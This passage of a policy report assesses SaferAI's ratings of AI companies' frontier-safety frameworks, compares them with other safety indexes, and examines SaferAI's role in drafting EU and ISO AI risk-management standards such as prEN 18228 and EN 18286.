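Google DeepMind objected to its score in 2025, telling TIME that the assessments "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more or less than its framework describes. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but gets no credit for it, because its framework does not commit to the practice. xAI promised to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without the usual safety report.

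SaferAI reads only the frameworks, partly because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. Large companies also publish more, so counting everything would favour them. SaferAI also thinks companies should make these commitments in public, where others can hold them to account. These reasons justify treating the score as a measure of what outsiders can rely on, but not of how safely a company behaves. Many people will read a headline about "weak" risk management as a claim about the company's behaviour.

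SaferAI's researchers check whether a company's framework describes the right processes, but they do not judge how well those processes work. They acknowledge that a company could define its capability thresholds clearly, score well, and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a company manages risk effectively, and an ISO certificate has much the same weakness.

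Another problem is that a low score partly measures how far a company is from SaferAI's view of good practice. SaferAI derived all 65 criteria from its own framework, which three of the paper's six authors had helped to write. The paper responds that the framework adapts methods from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, and that many of the criteria match practices with broad support in a 2023 survey of experts. It calls the criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and says that low scores are to be expected in a young field. It also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its own framework. That help may be the only reason G42 scored higher than Meta and Google DeepMind, though it still scored just 24%.

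The weights are also a judgement, and the order of the top companies depends on them. If analysis and evaluation counted for 40% of the total and the other parts for 20% each, OpenAI would move narrowly ahead of Anthropic. Someone who shares SaferAI's concern with stated limits could reasonably choose those weights. Some companies' scores for a part of the framework also differ by up to four points between the paper's main text and its appendix, so the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind means very little.

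The finding that scores are generally low is more robust. No company exceeded 50% in any of the four parts, so no reweighting could lift a company's overall score above 50%. A critic would have to dispute the criteria or how SaferAI applied them. Critics can do so because SaferAI publishes its reasons, and this is its best answer to the charge of subjectivity.

### Two other assessments

In April 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing risk from general-purpose AI. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the university found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees. It called for better documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and the management of models after release. SaferAI also found gaps in both areas.

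The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling far more capable systems. They used public material and companies' answers to a survey, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

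Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both the index and SaferAI's ratings, though both show serious gaps even at these two companies. Google DeepMind ranks well ahead of Meta overall in the index but slightly behind it in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework contains more of these on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language. That may not fully explain the difference, because Google DeepMind also scores slightly higher when the index grades the safety frameworks separately (C against C-).

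The agreement on frameworks is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the index assesses them under the same four headings as SaferAI. The criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet from an earlier edition of the index, also have nearly the same wording and weights as SaferAI's. The panel sets its own grades, but it has assessed the frameworks partly using SaferAI's categories.

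The two have moved in different directions on Anthropic over time. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks was a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), a C+ in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) that December, and a B- in July 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitment. The panel's reviewers wrote that weaker pause pledges at four companies, including Anthropic, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But they also gave Anthropic credit for a comparatively detailed framework and for committing to outside audits, and evidently thought that these outweighed the weaker pledge.

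Despite Anthropic's better grade, the Future of Life Institute wants the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. SaferAI has been asking for the same change.

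## SaferAI's part in writing European and international standards

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risks it poses, gives special standing only to harmonised standards, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has none. James Gealy of SaferAI is helping to write a harmonised standard on risk management, which has given SaferAI a chance to add some of what it finds missing elsewhere.

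### How a standard gains legal weight

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for a standard that covers part of a law. Experts chosen by national standards bodies draft it in a joint committee called JTC 21. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry", normally followed by a second, formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

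According to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), if a company shows that its system complies with a cited standard, regulators and courts presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A regulator who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Companies may ignore the standard and interpret the law for themselves, but then they don't get this presumption.

The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could be used for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it reported finding "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems, and said it had ruled the standard unsuitable. The first difference is probably the one between risk to an organisation's objectives and risk of harm to people. CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry that winter on adopting ISO/IEC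 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) pointed out that they did not intend it to become a harmonised one.

They wrote EN 18286 for that purpose instead. Its first draft failed the enquiry in January 2026 because too few countries were in favour and their share of the population was too small. The draft drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the standard's approval to June. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This made EN 18286 the first harmonised standard under the Act.

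The two standards overlap enough for a company to build on its existing work. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* advises companies that have implemented 42001 to use a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system. The main difference is that a company using 42001 chooses its own objectives for AI, while EN 18286 starts from the law's requirements. EN 18286 is still a management standard, so the presumption covers a company's quality management system and not the safety of a particular product.

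### What SaferAI works on

AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* lists Gealy as co-leader of the European project on AI risk management and editor of an international specification on testing language models. Z/Yen also lists a role for Gealy on a new item about AI safety at the joint ISO/IEC committee for AI. The item is "preliminary", meaning that the committee is exploring the subject before deciding whether to start a standard.

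| Document | Subject | SaferAI's part | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management for AI systems | Gealy co-leads the project | Enquiry draft in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red-teaming of advanced language models | Gealy is the editor | In development |
| ISO/IEC preliminary work item | Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Gealy is the editor | Preliminary in May 2026 |
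| EU code of practice | Duties of developers of general-purpose AI models | Involved, details not public | In use since 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies' voluntary reports on how they manage AI risks | Gealy contributed | In use since 2025 |

The specification on testing is the closest to SaferAI's framework, in which a benchmark score can serve as a key risk indicator. Two teams can get different scores from the same model if they prompt it differently or give it different tools, so a threshold means little without an agreed testing method. Such a method would make thresholds comparable between companies, though someone would still have to set them. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the 42119 series as still under development.

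SaferAI has no seat of its own on JTC 21. EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups, a recognised place in European standard-setting, and the EU helps fund their work. SaferAI's people attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). About 200 people had registered. National bodies hold the votes, so SaferAI's people have to persuade other experts from their own countries before they can influence a vote.

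Manifund, a charitable funding platform, mentions SaferAI's involvement in the EU code of practice and the G7 taskforce but does not specify what SaferAI contributed, so this evidence does not show that it was responsible for any particular requirement in either document. Under the G7's Hiroshima framework, companies answer questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers, but the framework does not set a level of risk that companies must stay below.

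### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission first asked for the standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its enquiry could skip the formal vote, in which case comments made during the enquiry would wait for the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

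The risk management standard will probably miss that date too. In late 2025 its drafters were still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on earlier comments. They finished the draft in December and sent it to the Commission, and the enquiry stage began on 7 May 2026. In Germany the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, an online preview of the draft, gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. The Commission would still have to assess the standard before citing it.

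The EU has postponed the rules that the standard supports, which gives companies more time to comply. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the late standards were one reason for the postponement.

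### Whether prEN 18228 closes the gap

The draft treats risk largely as SaferAI would want. It adopts the product-safety definition and counts any injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights as harm. Its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", which rules out insurance as a way of treating risk. It requires objective criteria for accepting both individual risks and the overall risk that remains after safeguards, and has an annex on the evidence behind those criteria. It describes an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", which reflects public values more than a company's own appetite for risk would.

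But the draft lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The draft's definition of severity also doesn't imply a numerical measure, so a provider may be able to comply without the kind of numerical limit SaferAI wants.

This is partly because of the subject. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content for a type of food because they have decades of experience and a laboratory test. They think similar numbers are unlikely for high-risk AI, which covers too many different products with too short a history. SaferAI would also prefer regulators to set the limit, and a committee of volunteers has a weak claim to decide how many deaths a society should tolerate. Requiring each provider to justify its criteria may be the most a standard of this kind can do.

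The draft also calls for providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. SaferAI's risk models for cyberattacks would probably count as experimental, since their developers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models also measure damage in dollars, but under the draft, damage to property is a harm only if it can also injure people or interfere with their rights.

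A more serious limitation, given SaferAI's concerns, is that prEN 18228 supports the rules for high-risk AI systems, which mostly concern particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and assisting in surgery. A provider following the draft starts from its system's intended purpose and then considers foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. This approach suits frontier models no better than the similar one in ISO/IEC 42001. The Act covers those models in a separate chapter, for which the Commission had not requested any standards by October 2026. A frontier developer could still apply the draft's process to its models, but even after the standard is published and cited, following it would not give the developer a presumption of compliance with the rules for those models.

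### What frontier developers have to do instead

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, which could pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Under it, developers write a safety and security framework, assess those risks, and set criteria in advance for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The criteria use measurable risk tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and include a safety margin. Developers go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

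The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8 of the code, which also requires developers to divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must give the people doing this work enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy "risk culture". The commitment closely resembles the governance part of SaferAI's framework, which includes risk owners, board oversight and internal auditors. This doesn't show that SaferAI wrote the commitment, because both the commitment and the framework follow established practice in other safety-critical industries.

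The code is closer than prEN 18228 to what SaferAI wants, since it applies to the right models and makes a developer's decision to proceed depend on criteria set beforehand. But developers still choose those criteria, and may express them as capabilities without giving a probability of harm. The code's legal effect is also weaker, because only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's briefing, although the Commission regards the code as a comparable practical tool.

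### Relying on standards bodies

The missed deadlines are a good reason not to leave frontier safety to standards bodies. The standards are planned for publication nearly four years after the Commission first requested them, and the capabilities of frontier models can change a great deal in a single year. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft their standards, so a large company can more easily send someone to years of meetings than a small nonprofit can.

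Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that drafting needs industry expertise, and cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey is less reassuring than it sounds because only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders can't check, because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations.

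Outsiders can't follow the discussions, because experts may not disclose working drafts or details of ongoing debates, and the public has no access to agendas or minutes. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone in a member country can comment once a draft reaches the enquiry stage, but they may have to pay for their own copy. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of prEN 18228, costs at least €173.40. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. In November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency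 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

These are also reasons for a group like SaferAI to take part. The committee will produce a standard with legal effect whether or not safety specialists attend, and if expertise is scarce, one well-prepared person can matter a lot. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, pressing for clear requirements on consumer protection. National bodies also don't simply approve what a working group sends them, as the failed vote on that standard's first draft shows. Gealy's influence is limited, however, because drafts need consensus and the experts must work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even when whoever pays them wants something else.

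SaferAI is both a critic and an author of standards. Siméon Campos called ISO's risk standards insufficient in 2023, and Gealy now edits documents at ISO. Criticising standards is consistent with trying to improve them, but SaferAI can't be an independent judge of prEN 18228, and its comparisons of that standard with others deserve some caution. Its position is also awkward because it gives companies no credit for safety practices that they keep out of their public frameworks, yet the committee's confidentiality rules prevent Gealy from describing the debates behind the draft. Readers will be able to compare the final standard with the May 2026 version, but they won't know which changes SaferAI wanted or opposed.
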